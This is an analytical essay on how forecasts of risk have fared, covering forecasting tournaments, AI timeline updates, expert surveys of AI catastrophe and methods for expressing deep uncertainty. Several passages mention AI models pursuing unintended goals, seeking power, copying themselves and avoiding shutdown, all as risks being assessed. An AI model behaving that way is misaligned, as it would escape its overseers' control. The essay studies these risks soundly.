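Knowing the outcomes often improved the next forecast. Two years of falling deaths cut the upper limit for vCJD by a factor of about 90, with no change in the basic model. McAndrew and Reich's experts began receiving feedback on their previous forecasts on 9 March 2020. They had underestimated weekly cases by 51% on average in the first four surveys, but their average error in the other nine was 2.5%.

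That improvement is less dramatic than it sounds because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the averages. The averages show that the experts stopped being too optimistic overall, but not that each forecast was within a few percent. Growth also slowed in April, which made the next week easier to predict, and for the last five surveys the researchers changed how the experts gave their answers.

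The hub's organisers responded to the unforeseen variants by including a hypothetical new variant in every round from early 2022. Howerton and colleagues treat these scenarios as valid throughout, but they had no data to check the assumptions about new variants, so the scenarios count as valid partly because their assumptions were harder to contradict. The first of these rounds still performed badly, but the next three were roughly right about the size of later waves and less accurate about their timing.

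McAndrew and Reich found that the same experts did well in some weeks and badly in others, and that weighting experts by past performance did not significantly improve on weighting them equally.

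## How estimates of AI progress and AI risk have fared

Researchers can score forecasts of AI's abilities by checking, for example, whether a model reached a certain test score by a certain date. They can't yet score a forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, because a few years without one fit almost any probability. For now, they can only check whether the probabilities people give are consistent and how people change them when they learn something new.

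### The tournament's first results

The broadest test so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on the main threats to humanity, such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, has scored the 38 of its 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

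The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result on each of four AI tests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
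| International Mathematical Olympiad (gold-medal level in July 2025) | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But rapid progress in AI raised all four results at once, so the combined ratio is probably closer to about 3 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

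The experts' advantage disappeared over the full set of questions. Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made them more accurate only on AI. Overall, the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

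Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the one that extended the trend.

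The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change would have failed badly on the AI tests, so the good record of such forecasts must come from other questions. Analysts estimating a risk from AI should still start by extending the trend, and give a specific reason whenever they depart from it.

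### Does short-range accuracy carry over to long-range risk?

The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of any of the risks to humanity by 2100.

Given this result, superforecasters cannot cite accuracy to defend their low estimates of extinction risk, nor can AI experts cite it to support their concern. People who were just as accurate as the superforecasters on these questions gave much higher estimates, and the accurate forecasters were no more worried than the rest.

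The superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises suggest that the main disagreement is about how much damage AI would do. An expert might argue that only the questions about AI are relevant and that experts did better on those, but those questions tested AI's abilities, and no mathematics test can settle the disagreement about damage.

A correlation near zero also does not prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant. Scores on 38 questions depend heavily on luck, which hides real relationships. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3, but skill explains only a tenth of the variation in scores. The expected correlation in the data is then 0.3 × √0.1, or about 0.09, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 169 participants.

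More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.1 to 1.

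### Abilities that arrived early

Other surveys have asked when AI would gain a particular ability. As described earlier, OpenAI's o3 matched the best team of virologists years before most experts in the biological study thought any model would. For its study of computer worms, GovAI asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster said 2029, so this time the superforecasters expected faster progress.

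Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos, which was much better at developing exploits than earlier models. GovAI now says that both dates look conservative, so the forecasts are probably too late. But the question is still open. GovAI does not think AI has met the condition yet, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available when it wrote.

Examples like these can mislead. If someone forecasts in 2025 that an ability will arrive in 2031, the only error anyone can detect by 2026 is that the ability arrived early. If the forecast expected the ability too soon, nobody can confirm that until 2031. To find out whether forecasters generally underestimate the pace of progress, we need questions with fixed dates, such as the tournament's questions about test scores, or a complete list of forecasts, including those that are still open.

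Some forecasts have been too fast. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might come to automate its own development and surpass people in 2027. They considered that year the most likely, although their median dates were later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they put it at about 75%. Forecasters grading their own work can choose how to average the results, and here averaging over individual predictions instead of categories already gave 75% in February.

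### One group's dates and a slower panel

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, brought its dates forward three times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said they had become somewhat more confident.

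The third change was much larger. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

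Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7. In August, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

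When something happens that a model gave only a 4% chance, that is a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. For one of their new forecasts, they kept only the old model's simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by about the right amount. This gives a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. But the model gave those futures a very low probability, and whatever unusual assumptions produced the speed-up also affect what happens next. The group's simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

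The estimate of the speed-up is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, which implies that AI's contribution is anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 if its share is still 80%. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its estimate. The November forecast may still be right, but the move from August to November depends heavily on one report.

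All three changes went in the same direction, which is weak evidence that the group reacts too slowly. If a forecaster can predict which way her next revision will go, she should make it now. But three changes would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 using a slower range of scenarios. In the "rapid" scenario, AI matched or surpassed the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds to something similar, excluding physical tasks, before 2028. The difference may be partly due to timing, since the panel answered months before METR published its estimate. If the AI Futures Project is right, the difference should be obvious by the end of 2027.

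### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

The two sides disagree far more about catastrophe than about progress. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting. The median time spent was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group.

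They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group (median) | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics (median) | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the groups' estimates narrowed from a factor of 250 to about 170, but little of this small change came from persuasion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap.

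The organisers also asked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, usually known by 2030, would change people's minds. The worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Many sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, but said they would respond to evidence that those arguments were coming true. News that would reassure one group might therefore have little effect on the other.

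To see how much an answer could matter, consider one of the study's illustrations. A worried participant starts at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% with that answer and rise to 29.7% without it. The average has to match what she believes now:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

In the matching example for a sceptic who starts at 1%, an alarming answer raises the estimate to 3.4% and its absence lowers it to 0.4%. These are strong questions by the study's standards, but even the alarming answer leaves the sceptic far below 25%.

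One of the strongest cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, since a positive finding would worry the sceptics and a negative one would reassure the other side. On average, the participants' answers implied that learning the result would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Progress on many other AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effects were even weaker cruxes. This matches the tournament's finding that accuracy about the near future was not associated with any particular view of the distant future.

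Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important areas by 2100. Their estimates of the chance that AI would do severe harm within the next 1,000 years were also similar, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

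This suggests that much of the disagreement is about speed. Speed is not the whole explanation, because the 1,000-year question also counted less extreme outcomes, such as AI halving the population or making people very unhappy. Since both the period and the harm changed, we cannot tell how much each contributed to the agreement. The 22 people were also chosen for their strong disagreement, so their answers do not show how opinion is distributed among experts.

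### Eighteen catastrophes at 10% each

Participants in the tournament and the collaboration estimated the probability of the end of humanity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covered smaller disasters and reported much higher probabilities. It was a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the highest level, "catastrophic", if organisations and governments took no extra measures.

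One way to test numbers like these is to work out what they imply together. If the 18 risks are independent and each has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 is:

1 − 0.90¹⁸ = 85%

Few people who follow AI would say that a catastrophe within five years is that likely. Saeri and colleagues warn against this conclusion in a footnote, since they did not ask about the combined risk and the outcomes are probably correlated. Correlation can change the combined risk a lot. Suppose AI development has a 20% chance of going badly. If it does, each risk has a 45% chance of becoming a catastrophe, and otherwise each has a 1.25% chance. Every risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 36%.

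The categories also overlap. If AI helps someone make a biological weapon, the attack could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", which had the two highest probabilities, at 21.0% and 21.5%. In the extreme case where catastrophes in the other categories occur only alongside one in the most likely category, the combined risk is 21.5%. The study is therefore consistent with any combined risk from about a fifth to near certainty.

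It is also possible that no expert believed anything close to 85%. The experts rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. The 18 figures are averages over different groups, and a group's average may not match what any of its members believes.

Those averages are means, which a few high answers can pull up. If eight experts out of ten say 2% and two say 45%, the mean is 10.6% and the median is 2%. The experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophes, so the medians could be well below the published averages. The averages might also overstate how worried experts in general are because, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk, and answer only about their own specialism, may be more worried than other experts.

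The definition of a catastrophic harm matters at least as much. A harm was catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage or something comparable, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. At the value Righetti put on deaths from an epidemic, $100 billion is equivalent to about 12,000 deaths, far below the threshold of a million. An expert who thought mainly about money could therefore reasonably give a much higher probability than one who thought about deaths, even if they agreed about what would happen.

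The figures offer some help in comparing risks. Assuming that companies and governments took practical, cost-effective measures, the experts lowered their probability of a catastrophe caused by dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, and of one caused by competition between AI developers from 16.6% to 7%. But larger risks have more room to fall, and each expert had to imagine the measures, so the changes do not show which measures would work.

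MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, puts the finding more strongly, saying that 18 areas "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. It adds that a 10% risk over five years would be intolerable under most risk-management frameworks. The paper itself describes its numbers as summaries of expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. One of the frameworks it cites is a US government guideline for dams, whose safety engineers can study many past failures. A 10% risk of catastrophe would be intolerable by almost any standard, but the survey cannot establish whether the risk is 10%.

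### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the May and June 2026 survey of its expert panel. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

The 62% estimate is for a much smaller harm over a much longer period than the Delphi study's 10%, so the higher figure isn't necessarily more alarming. Many plane crashes kill more than fifty people. A 62% risk spread evenly over about 25 years is about 4% a year. The money threshold is much harder to reach than the threshold for deaths, so events that kill dozens of people probably account for most of the 62%.

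The panel's answers allow a rough test of the Delphi figures. The panel's experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. The chance of one by 2031 is then about 0.62 × 0.25, or 16%. Any single event that kills a million people or causes $100 billion of damage would also meet the panel's definition, so the panel's answers imply that the chance of such a catastrophe by 2031 is at most about 16%. Yet the Delphi experts gave 21.5% to dangerous capabilities alone.

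The two results can still be reconciled, because any of several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The Delphi question assumed no new safety measures, while the panel could allow for them. With practical measures, the Delphi figure falls to 12%. The Delphi question also includes harms without a death toll or a price, and its money threshold can apply to losses that build up gradually. For example, Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Even without growth, such losses would pass $100 billion in five years, although AI is responsible for only part of them. The panel's figures are also medians, while the Delphi study's are means. An 85% chance of at least one catastrophe would be much harder to reconcile with the panel's answers.

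The panel also estimated the risk of a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Risk ratio | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The institute describes the effect of rapid progress as roughly a fivefold increase, which is right for the two longer periods but not for the shortest. These are conditional forecasts, so the ratio may also reflect other differences between a world with rapid progress and one without it.

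The answers pass a simple consistency check. With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk of such a disaster from any cause by 2100 at 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the experts attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI. If that share is the 2% in the table, the total is about 6.7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. Medians do not have to add up this neatly, and consistent numbers can still all be wrong, but the experts seem to have treated AI as adding to a fairly stable background risk.

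Some of the panel's forecasts about harm can be scored much sooner. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released them. As with the chemical attacks in Lugar's survey, whether the event counted depended on a small difference in wording.

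### What does a "low" risk mean?

AI companies assess the risks of their own models, often without giving a probability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. One of its main claims is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and that Anthropic has not noticed. It bases this on four arguments. Experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of the actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely".

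How unlikely is the combination? Suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that we would have given even odds before hearing any of the arguments. If the four are independent pieces of evidence, we can multiply their odds:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 = 0.018

This is a probability of about 1.8%. If all four depend on the same underlying evidence, the combined probability could be as high as 20%. The phrase "very unlikely" could describe any probability in this range, which spans a factor of 11.

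Anthropic also considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from this kind of misalignment. If that means 60%, the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail is between 0.7% and 8%. The risk of a catastrophe is lower, because the model would also have to attempt something catastrophic and be capable of it. But some readers would call 0.7% low and 8% high, so Anthropic's wording doesn't settle whether the risk is low or high.

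In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low as of July, but for different reasons. They thought it was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

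How long the risk stays low depends on why it is low. If good training keeps it low, the next model may be equally safe, but if a lack of ability does, the risk will rise as models improve, and the same method of assessment might still produce a rating of "low". Putting a number on each part of the argument would have made this difference clear without an outside review.

The review is limited evidence about the size of the risk. Jurkovic and colleagues called it relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions.

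Anthropic also assesses the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. Its February report rated this risk "very low", but METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that rating. By August, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the new rating, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can't tell from these ratings alone whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

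## Ranges, bounds and break-even values in place of one probability

Anthropic calls the risk "low," which doesn't tell readers how large it is, while a single percentage would suggest that someone had measured it. When a risk could be ten or a thousand times higher or lower than their best guess, analysts can instead report it with methods such as ranges, bounds and break-even values. Each leaves something out, and the best choice depends on what the reader has to decide.

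### Order-of-magnitude bands

An analyst can divide the scale into bands, each usually spanning a factor of ten, and report which band the risk falls in. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses bands in its workbook, partly because exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. The workbook has nine levels of likelihood, the highest for odds from 1:1 to 1:10 and the lowest for odds below one in a trillion. It also has six levels of severity, which cover deaths, economic damage and harm to the environment. Assessors can give one scenario several combinations of likelihood and severity, and they record the evidence and assumptions behind each.

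Bands are easy to combine. If an accident has a 0.1–1% chance each year and would kill 10,000 to 100,000 people, the expected death toll is 10 to 1,000 a year. Each band spans a factor of ten, so their product spans a factor of 100.

A single band can still be too narrow. Righetti's 90% interval for the baseline risk of an epidemic, 0.02% to 1.4% a year, overlaps three bands. Reporting only the middle one, 0.1–1%, would exclude values that Righetti considered possible.

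Bands also hide some changes and exaggerate others. A risk that rises from 0.11% to 0.9% stays in the same band, while one that rises from 0.9% to 1.1% moves up. Bands are therefore a poor way to show the effect of a safeguard that halves a risk. Wider bands hide more. In the severity scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, the lowest level covers financial losses below $10,000, the highest starts at $100 billion, and the three levels in between cover a ten-million-fold range.

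When assessors disagree, Wisakanto and colleagues have them select the highest reasonable estimate, to avoid understating the risk. This is a sensible precaution for one scenario, but adding up these estimates across many scenarios would give too high a total.

### Why the mean can be far above the median

A credible interval can start and end anywhere, so it avoids the problem of arbitrary edges. But an interval that spans several orders of magnitude can mislead readers about the average. Suppose a disaster is equally likely to kill 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 people. The median is 100 deaths, but the mean is 2,222 because the largest value is greater than all the others combined.

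For a lognormal distribution, the gap depends only on the width of the interval:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(top / bottom) / 3.29 for a 90% interval

| Top of the interval divided by the bottom | Mean divided by median | Chance that the true value is below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 64% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 92% |

An interval of 10 to 10,000 deaths a year therefore has a median of about 320 and a mean of about 2,900. The true value is as likely to be above the median as below it, but calculating expected harm requires the mean.

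The mean is also the less reliable of the two. In this example, about two-thirds of it comes from values above 10,000, which the interval leaves out. If deaths could not exceed 10,000, the mean would fall to about 980. Experts seldom have much evidence about values that high, and few surveys cover them. An analyst should give the interval, the median and the mean, and explain which assumptions about the most extreme outcomes went into the mean.

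### Sets of probabilities

To calculate a mean, the analyst has to say how likely each value in the range is. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley developed theories for people who cannot honestly do that. On their view, a person can hold a set of probabilities, such as every value from 0.01% to 1%, without treating any of them as more likely than the rest.

The basic rule for decisions is to reject an option if another is better under every probability in the set. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, and its annual probability is between 0.01% and 1%.

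| Option | Expected cost per year at 0.01% | Expected cost per year at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Buy a safeguard that removes the risk | $50 million | $50 million |
| Shut the activity down | $2 billion | $2 billion |

Shutting down is always the most expensive option, so the rule eliminates it. The rule leaves the other two, because doing nothing is cheaper at 0.01% and the safeguard is cheaper at 1%.

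Critics see this as a serious defect, because the official still has to do something. One reply is that the evidence does leave the choice open, and picking a single probability would only hide that. This is fair, but it doesn't help the official decide. Levi's answer was to apply a further test to the remaining options, such as comparing their worst cases. At worst, doing nothing might have an expected cost of $1 billion and the safeguard only $50 million, so the official buys the safeguard. The drawback is that the choice now depends on the highest probability in the set, so anyone who can get a more pessimistic figure into the set can change the decision.

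The philosopher Adam Elga raised a different objection in 2010. Suppose someone's probabilities for an event range from 10% to 80%. One bet costs her $10 if the event happens and pays $15 if it doesn't. Another pays $15 if it happens and costs $10 if it doesn't. Her range doesn't require her to take either bet, so she may refuse both, although taking both would guarantee her $5. A defender of ranges can answer that if she knows both bets are coming, she should judge them as a package, which is better than refusing both under every probability in her range. That works for two bets made together, but it is harder to apply to a government that makes thousands of separate decisions about risk and cannot see most of them in advance.

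### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends two further measures for AI. Lohn introduces them with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three.

- Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Only one face definitely has a star, so the belief that you will roll one is 1/6.
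- Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Two faces are definitely blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- The probability is 1/3 if the unseen faces have stars as often as the ones you have seen.

The 1/3 depends on an assumption that the other two figures do not. Someone who gave each unseen face an even chance of having a star would get 5/12 instead.

Belief and plausibility come from a theory by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, in which evidence can support a group of possibilities without favouring any one of them. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, describe an expert who gives a 0.3 probability that component A caused a failure and knows nothing about the other two possible causes, components B and C. A conventional analysis might split the remaining 0.7 equally, giving B a precise probability of 0.35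 that the expert has no evidence for. In Dempster-Shafer theory, B has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.7.

Lohn applies this to the two groups described earlier, who argued about AI for eight weeks. For each group, let C be its certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N its certainty that none will, and I its ignorance, where C + N + I = 1. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N).

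| | C | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 99.85% | 25% |
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 50.05% | 0.1% |

With these values, the groups would have the same belief in a catastrophe, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They would disagree about how strong the case against a catastrophe is. Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the participants for these figures.

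The example also shows how fragile such a probability can be. The worried group's 25% comes from the 0.2% of the total that isn't ignorance. If we split each group's ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the probabilities become about 50% and 25%, and the gap shrinks from 250-fold to twofold.

Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would distinguish an expert who has good reasons to expect safety from one who has no idea. But they would be hard to score, because no outcome with AI will show that a belief of 0.05% and a plausibility of 99.85% were wrong. Lohn acknowledges that analysts have had more practice at estimating probabilities, and argues that the main purpose of the extra questions is to describe the risk more clearly.

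### Combining sources that conflict

The theory runs into trouble when sources disagree. Its original method, Dempster's rule, multiplies the weights that two sources give to compatible possibilities, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and scales up the rest until they add to 1. Sentz and Ferson recount an example by computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99% sure a patient has meningitis and allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. A second doctor is 99% sure the patient has concussion and also allows a 1% chance of a tumour.

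The doctors agree only on the tumour, which gets a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict. The rule discards the conflict and divides by the weight that remains, so the tumour's weight becomes 0.0001 / 0.0001 = 1. This means the combined result is certainty that the patient has a tumour, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

That conclusion would be right if both doctors were infallible, because each has ruled out the other's diagnosis. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic*, a 2022 paper, explains that the rule gives such results when its assumption of reliable sources is false, and that analysts can discount each source before combining them. A small discount is enough to remove the absurd result here. If we treat each doctor as 90% reliable and assign the other 10% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the tumour about 1%, and meningitis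 and concussion 47% each.

Another remedy, Yager's rule, treats the conflict between the doctors as ignorance. The tumour then has a belief of 0.0001 and a plausibility of 1. This range avoids false precision but is too wide to help the patient much. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) proposes assessing each doctor's statement separately instead of merging them, so someone still has to decide between meningitis and concussion.

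The choice of method matters even when experts roughly agree. Lohn imagines two who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen.

| What the other 85% and 80% mean | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
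| The same certainty, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same certainty, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Belief varies more than tenfold even though the experts' two numbers never change. Most of the difference comes from what the experts meant by the remainder, which an analyst can ask them. All five rows assume that the experts' evidence is independent. For experts who have read the same papers, Lohn suggests a form of geometric averaging instead, which gives a belief of 0.052 for the 30% reliable experts.

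### When the argument itself may be wrong

These formats describe uncertainty that the analyst has noticed, but a report may also contain a mistake that nobody has found. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that when a report puts a risk at one in a billion, that figure is the probability assuming the report's argument is sound.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either when the argument is sound or when it is flawed, so we add the two cases:

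P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the risk would then be one in a thousand:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. For a simple calculation, Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of the chance of error. At that rate, a model with 100 calculations has about a 10% chance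 of containing at least one mistake, though many mistakes would barely change the result.

One can estimate P(A), the probability that an argument is sound, by separately assessing its theory, the model that applies the theory, and the calculations. If these have a 99.9%, 99% and 99% chance of being adequate, the argument has about a 2% chance of being flawed.

An unknown error could just as easily lower a risk near 50% as raise it, but it can raise a figure of one in a billion far more than it can lower it, because that figure is already close to zero. The correction is therefore important only for very small probabilities. It might turn 0.001% into 0.002%, but it would turn 10% into only 10.001%.

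Another objection is that no argument is certain, so the doubt can never disappear. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. This holds only if the arguments share no assumptions, which is hard to arrange when the same experts produce both.

The method's weak point is P(X given not A). A flawed proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous, so this number should be close to the risk we would have estimated without the argument. If that risk was already one in a billion, the correction changes nothing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva,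 would cause a disaster. No argument is reliable enough to support that figure by itself. But the correction cannot show whether the right figure is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁵, because that depends on how dangerous the collider would have seemed without the argument.

The same correction applies to the estimates of nuclear terrorism discussed earlier. If an attempt must pass 20 independent barriers, with a one-in-three chance of passing each, its chance of success is 1 in 3.5 billion. If there is a 1% chance that this model is wrong and Bunn's 5.6% is right, the chance per attempt is about 1 in 1,800. That figure depends almost entirely on two guesses, the 1% and the 5.6%, so presenting it as a new estimate would be false precision. The calculation does show that nobody should rely on the 1 in 3.5 billion figure.

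### Break-even values

Sometimes a decision does not require an estimate of the risk, only a judgement about whether it is above or below some value. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and the harm would cost $100 billion. The safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the annual probability by more than:

$50 million / $100 billion = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points

The reduction in risk matters here, not the total risk. If the safeguard would halve the risk, it justifies its cost only if the risk is above 0.1% a year.

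| Plausible reduction in annual probability | Value per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 5 percentage points | $200 million to $5 billion | Buy it |
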